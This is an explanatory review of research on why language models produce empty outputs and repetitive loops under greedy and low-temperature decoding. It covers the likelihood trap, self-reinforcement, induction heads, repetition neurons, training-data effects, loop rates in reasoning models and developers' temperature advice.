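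Yoshida and colleagues attribute the drop in empty modes, from 70.7% to 7.7%, to further training on examples that always contained a full response. Some modes that weren't empty were also poor. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 instructions, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the instruction itself.

Of these explanations, only low-entropy noise accounts for the particular kinds of junk that exact search finds, though it does not rule out the others. Its thresholds come from an idealised case in which good outputs are equally probable and the model is perfect, whereas real models add their own errors.

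### Searching at a fixed length

If only a few bad outputs are more probable than the good ones, excluding them should leave a good output as the most probable. Yoshida and colleagues tested this with length-conditional search, which looks for the most probable text of exactly a chosen length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model's most probable output overall was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. Its most probable translation of four tokens was "Four people died". At 12 tokens, it was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with a log-probability of −9.60.

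Once the required length was long enough for a complete sentence, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent and relevant, as were the most probable endings from a small story-writing model. Only a small amount of poor text seems to have ranked above good text that was almost as probable.

Exact search at a fixed length is very slow, however, and Yoshida and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens, which leaves little room for a loop. Zhang and colleagues fixed the length at 30 tokens and found copying and repetition among the most probable texts. Fixing the length therefore recovers good short translations but is unlikely to be enough for long, open-ended writing.

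For longer outputs, Yoshida and colleagues combined beam search with a second model that predicted whether a partial text would end up with a required property. For LLaMA-7B, that property was a high score from a model trained to rate answers. Human raters preferred the guided output in 55.0% of cases and ordinary beam search in 30.5%. This shows that some good answers had fairly high probability under LLaMA. It is weaker evidence about what the most probable outputs would be like once empty and repetitive ones were excluded, because the second model selected for quality in general and did not merely exclude such text.

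### Models trained on human preferences

Most of these experiments used models trained only to imitate text. Developers of chat models usually add preference training, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Often a separate reward model learns to predict those preferences and scores the answers during training. One might expect this to make probability a better guide to quality.

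Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, found that the answer depends on what one compares. Ideal preference training multiplies a text's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. In logarithms,

$$\log p_{\text{after}}(x) = \log p_{\text{before}}(x) + \frac{r(x)}{\beta} - \text{constant}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how strongly it counts. In a large collection of samples from the trained model, the average of the left-hand side settles near a fixed value. A collection with a higher average probability under the original model must then have a lower average reward.

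The experiment used a preference-trained version of Llama 2 7B with 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. It used a reward model's score as a proxy for quality and took each answer's probability from the model before preference training. Across individual answers, probability and reward rose together, with a correlation of 0.38. Across whole collections of answers, the correlation between average probability and average reward was −0.93. More probable answers thus tended to score higher, but settings that raised the average probability lowered the average score. Because the probabilities came from the model before preference training, the experiment does not show what the preference-trained model's own most probable answer looks like.

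In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested whether newer models' more probable answers were more often correct, using Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and programming. In versions trained further after the initial stage, higher-probability answers were usually correct more often across different questions. Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except a mathematics one.

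Probability is the weakest signal of accuracy when comparing answers to the same question, which is the comparison decoding has to make. Changing a method's settings to produce more probable answers lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. No method reliably beat ordinary sampling at a low temperature across the benchmarks.

In these models, higher probability still does not reliably mean higher quality, though the mismatch is smaller than in GPT-2. Neither paper searched for exact modes or asked people to rate the most probable texts, so they do not establish whether quality still collapses in those texts. But they give operators a reason not to assume that greedy decoding selects a model's best answer just because it picks the most probable token at each step.

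### Greedy decoding does not find the mode

The loops of greedy decoding are related to the likelihood trap, since greedy text is far more predictable than human text and people rate such text poorly. Aboulalaâ treats the two as the same thing, but the trap describes what very probable text is like, not how greedy decoding produces a loop without ever comparing whole texts.

In Stahlberg and Byrne's translation experiments, greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of sentences. It never returned an empty translation, but it would have done so for more than half of the sentences if it had always found the most probable one.

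A long loop is also unlikely to be the most probable text. GPT-2's greedy passages had a perplexity of 1.50, which gives a 200-token passage a probability of around 10⁻³⁵. Stopping immediately would be more probable unless the model assigned it a probability near zero, and the empty outputs from very wide beams suggest that GPT-2 did not. Greedy decoding continues because, at each step, some other token is more probable than the end-of-text token. Why the chosen token so often continues a repetition depends on how the model's next-token probabilities change once the context contains repeated text.

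## Why a loop keeps going once it has begun

Greedy decoding stays in a loop only as long as the loop's next token is the model's top choice. Each copy of the repeated text usually makes another copy more probable, an effect called self-reinforcement, even though people almost never write the same sentence three times in a row.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a loop as a text in which, from some step $T$ onwards,

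$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \geq T$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $n$ is the length of the repeated phrase. Pythia, a family of open research models, produced repetitions in 82% of cases when it used greedy decoding to continue 16,000 ordinary sentences from their first 50 characters.

### Each copy makes the next one more probable

Xu and colleagues measured self-reinforcement by giving the model repeated sentences. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They then added more copies, up to 100, and recorded the model's probabilities each time without having it generate any text. They tested 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of tokens picked at random from the vocabulary.

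Suppose a sentence has $L$ tokens, and $p_{n,l}$ is the probability of its $l$-th token after $n$ earlier copies. The average token probability is

$$\text{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_{n,l}$$

They also counted the share of tokens for which $p_{n,l}$ was higher than $p_{0,l}$, the probability in the first copy. The winner rate is stricter, because it counts such a token only if it is also the model's most likely next token. This makes it the more relevant measure for greedy decoding, which always selects that token.

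After a single copy, more than 90% of token probabilities had risen in each of the three collections, including the random strings. All three measures kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. They rose faster and reached higher values for real sentences than for random strings. When Xu and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. This is a problem for greedy decoding, which tends to produce sentences with a high initial probability.

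Self-reinforcement is sometimes reasonable. A document that already contains the same sentence fifty times is probably a song, a computer log or a damaged web page, so another copy is a good guess. The prediction is harder to defend after one copy, because people rarely repeat a whole sentence. Even then, most of the measured tokens come after the next copy has already begun. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how firmly a model continues a repetition than of how often it starts one.

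The effect also appears in text that models write themselves. In the lunar crater loop described earlier, the probability of "located" rose almost steadily from one copy to the next. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) counted the repeated tokens in ordinary GPT-2 XL output that had become more probable since their previous appearance. These made up 44.12% of greedy text but 17.62% of text from nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them to reach a set total probability. For runs of four tokens, the figures were 37.82% and 1.71%. Part of this gap arises because greedy text contains more repeats, so the figures don't isolate how strongly each repeat reinforces the next.

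### The arithmetic of escape

Random sampling can leave a loop by drawing an unlikely token. If a loop has $L$ tokens and each has probability $p$, the chance of completing another copy is $p^L$. The average number of further complete copies is then

$$\frac{p^L}{1-p^L}$$

For a loop of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability of each loop token | Chance of completing another copy | Average further copies under sampling | Further copies under greedy decoding |
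|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.006 | No end |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5 | No end |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9.5 | No end |
| 0.999 | 99% | 99 | No end |

If each token in the loop has a probability of 0.99, sampling completes about nine more copies on average before it leaves the loop. At 0.6, sampling almost never completes even one more, but greedy decoding still repeats forever because no other token can have a probability above 0.4. Greedy decoding stays in a loop as long as each of the loop's tokens remains the most probable next token, even if those probabilities aren't close to 1.

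Self-reinforcement tends to make a loop more likely to continue as it runs, so sampling has its best chance of escaping early. In Xu's experiment, the probabilities of repeating levelled off. As long as they stay below 1 by some fixed margin, sampling will eventually draw a different token. The model may then fall back into the loop, because the earlier copies are still in the context.

Lowering the temperature makes a loop much harder to escape. Suppose the loop token has probability 0.99 and one other token has the remaining 0.01. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of the loop token rise from 99:1 to 9,801:1, and the average number of further copies rises from about 9.5 to about 980. Sampling at a low temperature can therefore behave much like greedy decoding once a loop has begun.

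The last column of the table assumes that the top choice never changes, which is not guaranteed. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that models told to repeat a single word often failed and produced unrelated text instead. The paper links this failure to the unusually large weight models give to the first token of a text. Some very simple loops may therefore break down even without random draws.

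### Why a limited context does not explain short loops

One could argue that greedy decoding must eventually stop or loop, whatever the model has learned. Suppose the model's context is limited to the last 1,000 tokens. Greedy decoding always makes the same choice from the same 1,000 tokens, so if that exact window recurs, everything after it repeats too. Because the number of possible windows is finite, a text that never stops must eventually repeat a window, and from then on it is periodic.

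The argument is valid, but it says almost nothing about real loops. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible windows is

$$50{,}000^{1000} \approx 10^{4699}$$

The text could run for about that many steps before it had to repeat. Even if each new window were a random pick from all possible windows, we would expect the first repeat only after about $10^{2350}$ steps. Yet most of Holtzman's greedy GPT-2 passages began looping within 200 tokens.

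In those passages the context also grew with every token, so the model never received the same input twice. A loop could form only because the model produced the same sequence of tokens from contexts that differed in length and in how many copies of that sequence they contained. The explanation therefore has to come from how the model responds to repeated text.

### How a model copies from its context

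Most language models are transformers, whose attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Some of these heads, called induction heads, continue patterns that have appeared before. *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern as [A][B]…[A]. When token A comes up again, the head raises the logit of B, the token that followed A last time.

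Suppose the context is "The crater is old. The crater". In the simplest known version of the circuit, the copying works like this:

1. An attention head in an early layer records, at each position, which token came just before. The position of "is" then carries the information that it follows "crater".
2. At the latest "crater", an induction head gives most of its weight to earlier positions that follow "crater", and so finds "is".
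3. The induction head copies what it found, which raises the logit of "is".

If greedy decoding then selects "is", the same steps favour "old", then the full stop, then "The". After ten copies, ten earlier positions match and all point to the same next token, which would explain why the probabilities rise with each copy.

This kind of copying helps produce the repetition that good text needs. It also supports in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Removing the circuit entirely to prevent unwanted repetition would therefore harm both.

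### What happens when researchers switch parts off

The circuit makes loops plausible, but researchers have to interfere with it to show that it causes them. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) studied neurons, the individual units in the layers that process each position after attention. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models and compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before the loop began with its activity in the next 30. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept growing as the repetition continued.

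They then took 100 new looping texts from each model and set these neurons to zero from the point where the loop began. This removed up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings, so most loops continued even with the neurons off. Forcing the neurons on caused loops in texts that had not looped. In one example, a passage about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences it had written before the intervention. But forcing on randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in general.

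*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) takes a similar approach with features, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons. It reports that activating repetition features increased repetition more in GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, than in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, compared repetition neurons with induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling the 3% of heads that most strongly matched earlier patterns sharply reduced the number of loops, but disabling more heads brought loops back. Disabling random heads also reduced loops somewhat. Disabling repetition neurons in the last layers cut loops by up to 40%.

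Disabling either the induction heads or the late neurons damaged in-context learning. In tests where the model saw ten labelled examples and had to recognise patterns such as "XHXH", disabling the heads lowered its success on patterned inputs by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task, and disabling the late neurons lowered it by 38 to 68. Repetition neurons in the middle layers were a better target, because switching off 250 of them reduced repetition while lowering success on the same tests by at most 7 points and translation quality by less than one BLEU point.

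Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons, which reproduce it. As evidence, they report that disabling both damaged pattern recognition more than disabling either alone. This only weakly supports a strict sequence, in which disabling either one should do as much damage as disabling both. The result fits at least as well with two mechanisms that work partly in parallel. Hiraoka and Inui had also found that repetition neurons and induction heads were not concentrated in the same layers in Pythia and Llama, although they partly overlapped in Gemma.

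Other heads may counteract copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes heads in GPT-2 that reduce the model's overconfidence, while most heads increase it, and discusses the theory that these suppressing heads form to counteract naive copying. An intervention that also disables some of them could make repetition more likely, which is one possible reason why disabling more heads stops helping.

### Starting a loop and sustaining it

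Much of the evidence on induction heads comes from models that were told to repeat text. Wang and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repeat a token a set number of times and found that it often ran far past the target. Gradually weakening the induction heads, by dividing their output at step $t$ by $\log(t+2)$, stopped the runaway repetition. The paper has since been withdrawn, and its results are inconsistent. The text describes the model as accurate up to 512 repetitions, but a table lists about 119 when the target was 512. A model told to repeat a token may also be doing something different from one that drifts into a loop.

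Mahaut and Franzon tested this difference. They took loops that Pythia had entered by itself and built a second set of prompts that already contained the repeated phrase twice. Both kinds of prompt led to the same output. In the spontaneous loops, the repeated tokens had high probability from the start, whereas in the prompted loops their probability began much lower and rose over the first few copies.

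Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how much each attention head favoured the loop's next token over the strongest alternative. Two heads supported copying in both prompted and spontaneous loops, but in spontaneous loops they reached full strength only around the second repetition. Many other heads also contributed to spontaneous loops, and none worked strongly against them, whereas some heads did work strongly against prompted loops. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something other than the copying circuit starts a spontaneous loop, and that the circuit is triggered once the context contains enough repetition. This remains a hypothesis about causes because their method estimates each head's contribution without disabling the head.

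If repeated text in the context sustains a loop, removing that text should end the loop. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using greedy decoding to generate up to 2,500 tokens from prompts designed to cause loops. During a loop, some attention heads concentrated on a short stretch of recent text. The researchers' software detected this pattern and deleted the repeated stretch from the cache, which stores the information a model uses to refer back to earlier tokens. The share of runs that ended in a loop fell by more than 90 percentage points. The software also discarded some older context, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the repeated text, but it shows that changing what the model can refer back to is often enough to end a loop.

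### Do loops come from the language?

Researchers also disagree about why models have this tendency in the first place. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, trace it to the statistics of language. They begin with a simplified model in which each word depends only on the word before it. Let $B$ be the table of probabilities that one word follows another, leaving out the end of the text, and let $m$ be the average number of different words that can follow a given word. Their measure of repetition is

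$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{m^k}$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})$, adds up each word's chance of returning to itself after $2k$ steps, enough to go round a loop of $k$ words twice. Dividing by $m^k$ accounts for the many other paths the text could have taken. Under greedy decoding, each word has only one possible successor, so $m = 1$ and the division has no effect. If the successors form even one loop, the sum grows without limit.

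The theory also predicts which words make repetition more likely. A word has high inflow if many other words are likely to lead to it, as "of", "in" and "on" all lead to "the". Text that keeps returning to such a word has many opportunities to repeat itself. Fu and colleagues merged common pairs such as "of the" into single tokens, which reduced repetition in both translation and open-ended text.

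Their extension to real language models assumes that earlier context changes the word-to-word probabilities only by small, random amounts. Xu and colleagues object that loops show positive feedback over long stretches of text. In the simplified model, "oranges" is equally likely after "love" however many copies came before, whereas in a real model it becomes systematically more likely with each copy. The theory can explain how greedy decoding returns to a familiar word, but it leaves out this self-reinforcement.

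### Do loops come from the training data?

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that models learn to loop from ordinary repetition in their training text. They sorted each of five datasets by how repetitive its passages were, divided it into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. Sorting could also have separated different kinds of writing, so the correlation alone doesn't show that repetition was the cause.

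In their stronger experiment, they kept the text the same but randomly stopped the attention heads, during training, from using phrases that occurred more than once in a passage. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the results for greedy text from models trained on Wikipedia articles. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Training method | Duplicate two-word runs | Perplexity on real text |
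|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.05% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33% | 23.50 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.78% | 28.26 |
| Human text, for comparison | 3.56% | – |

Hiding repeated phrases reduced repetition far more than hiding random tokens, but it made the model worse at predicting human writing. When Li and colleagues hid earlier occurrences of a word from a normally trained model, the word's probability fell noticeably if it was tied to the passage's topic, but hardly changed if it was a grammatical word. Models seem to learn copying because it helps them predict topic words that return throughout a text, which is probably why hiding repeated phrases made prediction worse.

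The same paper tested the high-inflow theory. Merging all high-inflow pairs lowered the rate of duplicate two-word runs from 47.05% to 41.91%. Merging only the pairs that occurred repeatedly achieved most of this reduction, lowering the rate to 43.62%, while affecting about a quarter as many words. Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs raised the rate to 52.41%. The benefit of Fu's method seems to come from removing repetition, not from reducing inflow itself.

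Training data still influences repetition in larger models and after further training. Among Meta's OPT models, repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters but changed little beyond that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself often. Before further training, 47.79% of the two-word sequences in Llama 2 7B's output were duplicates. Training it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered this to 15.08%, while training it on more repetitive instructions made from Wikipedia raised it to 54.10%. However, the two datasets differ in style as well as repetition.

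These results don't rule out copying circuits as an explanation, because hiding earlier phrases also removes much of the benefit of learning to copy and so may prevent the circuits from developing. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that training on repeated data can disrupt induction heads, a type of copying circuit. However, that finding concerns material the model sees many times during training rather than a phrase that recurs within one passage.

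### Can the same data produce different behaviour?

If training data alone determined repetition, models trained on the same text should behave alike. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 existing models. Each model received two random tokens and predicted the most probable next one, then kept predicting from only the latest two tokens. Zúñiga counted how many of 96 starting pairs led each model to repeat a single token forever.

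Pythia-160M did this from 43.2% of starts, and GPT-Neo-125M from 5.2%. Both are transformers of similar size trained on the same text, the Pile. The difference held across the larger and smaller models in each family. Most of these models tended to arrive at the same token, a line break, but a line break usually led to another one only in the Pythia models. Something other than the training text and model size must account for this, possibly the architecture, the tokenizer, the order of the training data or some other choice. The comparison did not control for these.

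The study further weakens the high-inflow theory. In 12 of the 13 models where the comparison was possible, the token that the paths most often reached had unusually high inflow, but common words generally do. When Vera Zúñiga compared each of the 13 tokens with others of similar frequency, only one had higher inflow.

The test provides little evidence about loops in ordinary use. It counts only endless repetition of one token, so a model that cycles through a longer phrase scores zero. With a two-token window, every path must eventually become periodic by the pigeonhole argument, so a low score may mean longer loops rather than fewer. Adding a nine-token prompt can change a model's result substantially. When the window grew to 16 tokens, the single-token endings disappeared in four of the six models tested.

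A comparison of finished models also cannot refute Li's experiment, which changed what a model could learn from and measured the effect. The two findings are compatible because repetition in the data can encourage copying, while other design choices determine how strongly a particular model copies. To separate these influences, researchers would need to train several model families on the same text, with and without its repetition, and count the loops in their ordinary output.

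## Why reasoning models loop at low temperature

Reasoning models learn from long chains of reasoning that contain deliberate repetition, such as restating the problem, checking a result twice, or abandoning an approach and starting again. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the amount of such repetition in the training data helps determine how much a model loops, which would explain why reasoning models loop more than instruction-tuned models from the same families.

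### Loop rates under greedy decoding

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, without a repetition penalty, and counted a loop when a string of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Even at temperature zero, repeated runs did not always produce the same output. In a separate check, five greedy continuations of the same text included two different ones.

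Several of the models were trained by distillation, in which a smaller student model trains on text generated by a stronger teacher model. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1 for the R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B for the OpenThinker3 models.

| Model | Greedy responses that loop |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
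| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% |

Looping decreased as temperature rose, and within each family the larger models looped less. Both patterns also appeared on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The more informative result is that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more than its teacher, because a student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore blame errors in learning, meaning systematic differences between the probabilities in the training text and those the model learns.

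Looping also depends on how hard the problem is. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third of the AIME problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest third, with difficulty ranked by accuracy at temperature 0.8. Some of this gap may exist because hard problems usually need longer working, which gives a response more chances to enter a loop. The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated remarks such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

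### When repeating is easier than progressing

The first of the paper's two explanations concerns steps that are hard to learn. Suppose that at some point in the working, the training text repeats an earlier remark with probability $p$ and takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$. Repeating is easy to learn, because the remark is already in the context. The correct step is hard if the model cannot tell it apart from other plausible ones. If there are $n$ candidates in all, including the correct one, the probabilities that best fit the training data are

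$$P(\text{repeat}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each candidate step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

If a repeat has probability $p = 0.3$ and the remaining 0.7 is split evenly among $n = 5$ indistinguishable candidate steps, each candidate gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore chooses the repeat, even though the training text moved forward 70% of the time. The repeat returns the model to a similar position, where the same choice arises again. In general, the repeat is the most likely option when $n > (1-p)/p$, which takes at least three candidates at $p = 0.3$ and ten at $p = 0.1$.

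Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion and tested it with a puzzle small enough that every probability is known. The puzzle is a star-shaped map. A start point leads to a junction with five branches, and the goal lies at the end of one of them. The training examples are walks that move one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the branch is the only hard step, since every other point on the map has a single exit. The researchers trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on two million walks, then tested it on new maps.

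Under greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal on only 5.48% of the maps, while picking a branch at random would succeed on 20%. On maps with shorter branches, the model learned to choose the correct branch and did not loop. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, which fixed a training error in the puzzle experiments but kept the main conclusions.

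This is harder to check in a real model, but one example fits. In the problem about two-letter words described earlier, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to form a word. The researchers cut its text just before the final loop and had both student and teacher continue. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. The researchers then drew 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and used GPT-5 to look for ideas that would help solve the problem. It found such ideas in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

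### When the model returns to the same mistake

In some loops, the model does move forward in its reasoning but repeats errors at similar decision points. When asked to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction, and started again.

To reproduce this, Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks in the star puzzle. At the junction, each walk now picked one of the five branches at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if the goal was not there. The model learned to give each branch a probability close to one fifth, but its small errors tended to favor the same branches at every visit. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable branch, so the model kept choosing the same ones. Under greedy decoding, the most-visited branch on each map received 11.84 visits on average, and the model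 reached the goal 44.43% of the time. At every nonzero temperature they tested, it succeeded on about 99% of maps.

Self-reinforcement could explain why a branch remains the most probable once the model has taken it. But the second most probable branch, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same across 60.29% of pairs of consecutive visits. Some of the persistence must therefore come from what the model learned, rather than from what it has just written.

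In this experiment, even a model with no learning errors would get stuck under greedy decoding, so "errors in learning" is not quite the right diagnosis. An error-free model would give each branch a probability of exactly one fifth. Greedy software breaks ties by a fixed convention, so it would choose the same branch every time. The walks in the training data relied on a random choice, which greedy decoding removes. The learning errors mostly determine which branch the model gets stuck on. A change to the training data supports this reading. When the walks favoured unvisited branches by a margin of 0.1, the model solved every map under greedy decoding and never revisited a branch.

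The two mechanisms can also combine. In a version with ten branches, the training walks took the correct branch with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. After the model tries one of these wrong branches, it can identify that branch, and the best estimate of its probability is 0.125. The model cannot distinguish the other nine, so it divides the remaining 0.875 evenly among them, or about 0.097 each. The branch that just failed is now the most probable choice. Greedy decoding solved 15.0% of these maps, compared with 79.8% at a temperature of 1.

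### Why temperature is only a stopgap

Raising the temperature lets a model leave a loop, but the correct step remains as improbable as before, so the model may need many attempts to find it. Pipis and colleagues measured this in a version of the first puzzle whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches. At a temperature of 1, the model's walks averaged 67.4 tokens, while a perfect learner's averaged 24.6. The model reached the goal on about 72% of maps within a token limit that was nearly always enough for the teacher. In the puzzle with equally probable branches, where the learned probabilities were almost right, the model's and perfect learner's walks at temperature 1 were nearly identical in length, at 29.56 and 29.92 tokens.

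The OpenThinker3 models resemble the first case. At high temperatures they mostly stopped looping but still wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B. An operator who raises the temperature on a small distilled model may therefore reduce looping but still get long responses.

Raising the temperature is usually worthwhile. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered 61.7% of a set of math problems correctly under greedy decoding and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6. It attributes the gap to responses that looped or ran into the length limit. The paper also shows that a score can depend heavily on whether the model finishes its responses. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised the model's accuracy by 1.0 to 5.5 points, but when the researchers forced an answer at the length limit, the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points.

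In one test outside mathematics, a higher temperature reduced looping but did not improve the reviews that the model completed. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) had Qwen3-8B review 200 stories. The loop rate fell from 14.5% under greedy decoding to 4.5% at a temperature of 1. On the stories that the model finished reviewing under every setting, agreement with the reference scores also fell slightly, from 0.497 to 0.482, where 1 is perfect agreement.

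### Repeated digits and repeated arguments

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops. Three of its seven task types are long calculations, such as extracting a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require a model to keep track of many steps that depend on one another, as in the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about who is lying. GPT-5 wrote 100 tasks of each type.

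The benchmark separates numerical loops, in which a pattern of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which the model repeats one or more sentences. Reasoning models produced both kinds, whereas ordinary instruction-tuned models produced numerical loops but few statement loops.

Statement loops began before the wording repeated. Duan and colleagues sorted the model's internal states for each sentence into 200 groups, so that sentences with similar content tended to fall together. The model began cycling through the same few groups while its sentences still differed in wording. Many of these sentences expressed doubt, such as "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." A monitor of the internal states flagged 64% to 76% of statement loops before any exact repetition, depending on the model, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

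A model can also loop without repeating itself exactly. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) found that a distilled R1 model wrote at least 16,000 tokens on 46 problems (9.2%) under greedy decoding and on 16 under sampling. In most of the long greedy responses, the model kept rechecking its work in new words, and only five contained much exact copying near the end.

The table shows how often models looped on LoopBench at temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, in that order. All runs used a mild repetition penalty, and none used greedy decoding.

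| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61%, 45%, 4% | 31%, 17%, 15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45%, 37%, 2% | 30%, 19%, 13% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45%, 36%, 2% | 21%, 14%, 11% |
| QwQ-32B | 8%, 6%, 2% | 38%, 24%, 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10%, 10%, 2% | 25%, 19%, 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7%, 5%, 1% | 30%, 22%, 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8%, 4%, 1% | 33%, 26%, 18% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33%, 13%, 9% | 20%, 28%, 39% |

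A temperature of 1.0 removed most statement loops but left many numerical ones, and Phi-4-reasoning produced more numerical loops as the temperature rose. Some of the numerical loops may not be failures. One sample task asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point, which the 500-token rule could count as a loop. The paper does not report how many tasks have repetitive correct answers like this one.

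### Do larger models loop less?

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. This seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but counting statement loops and numerical loops separately removes much of the conflict. Among the Qwen3 models at a temperature of 0.6, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 4.3% between the smallest and the largest, while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%, so the total changed little, from 29.3% to 30.7%. Loops on AIME problems are mostly repeated argument, which makes statement loops the closer comparison. Larger models had fewer of these in both the Qwen3 and R1-Distill families, though the 14B and 32B models were often about equal.

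The two papers also make different comparisons. Duan and colleagues argue against a size effect by citing a distilled 8-billion-parameter model that was among the most stable they tested. But that model belongs to a newer family than the R1-Distill-Qwen models, and family clearly matters more than size in their data, so size could still have an effect within a family. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also reports that larger models looped less in failed answers to AIME 2025 problems. It counted a loop when a model kept returning to an approach it had already rejected. These loops occurred in a substantial share of the failed answers under both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling.

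LoopBench provides mixed evidence on whether distillation makes models loop more. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are the same size, but at a temperature of 0.6 the distilled model had six times as many statement loops and fewer numerical ones. Pipis and colleagues make the narrower claim that a student can loop far more than its own teacher, which LoopBench was not designed to test.

### What developers advise

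Developers of reasoning models generally advise against greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues cite the model pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) lists the developers' recommended temperatures as 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

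Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* gives the most explicit warning, that a temperature below 1.0 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. It strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0. Newer Gemini models ignore the setting, so the advice doesn't apply to them.

Some advice combines a temperature setting with a penalty on repetition. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel quotes the page for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as recommending a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for reasoning tasks with thinking mode off. A presence penalty lowers the score of every token already used.

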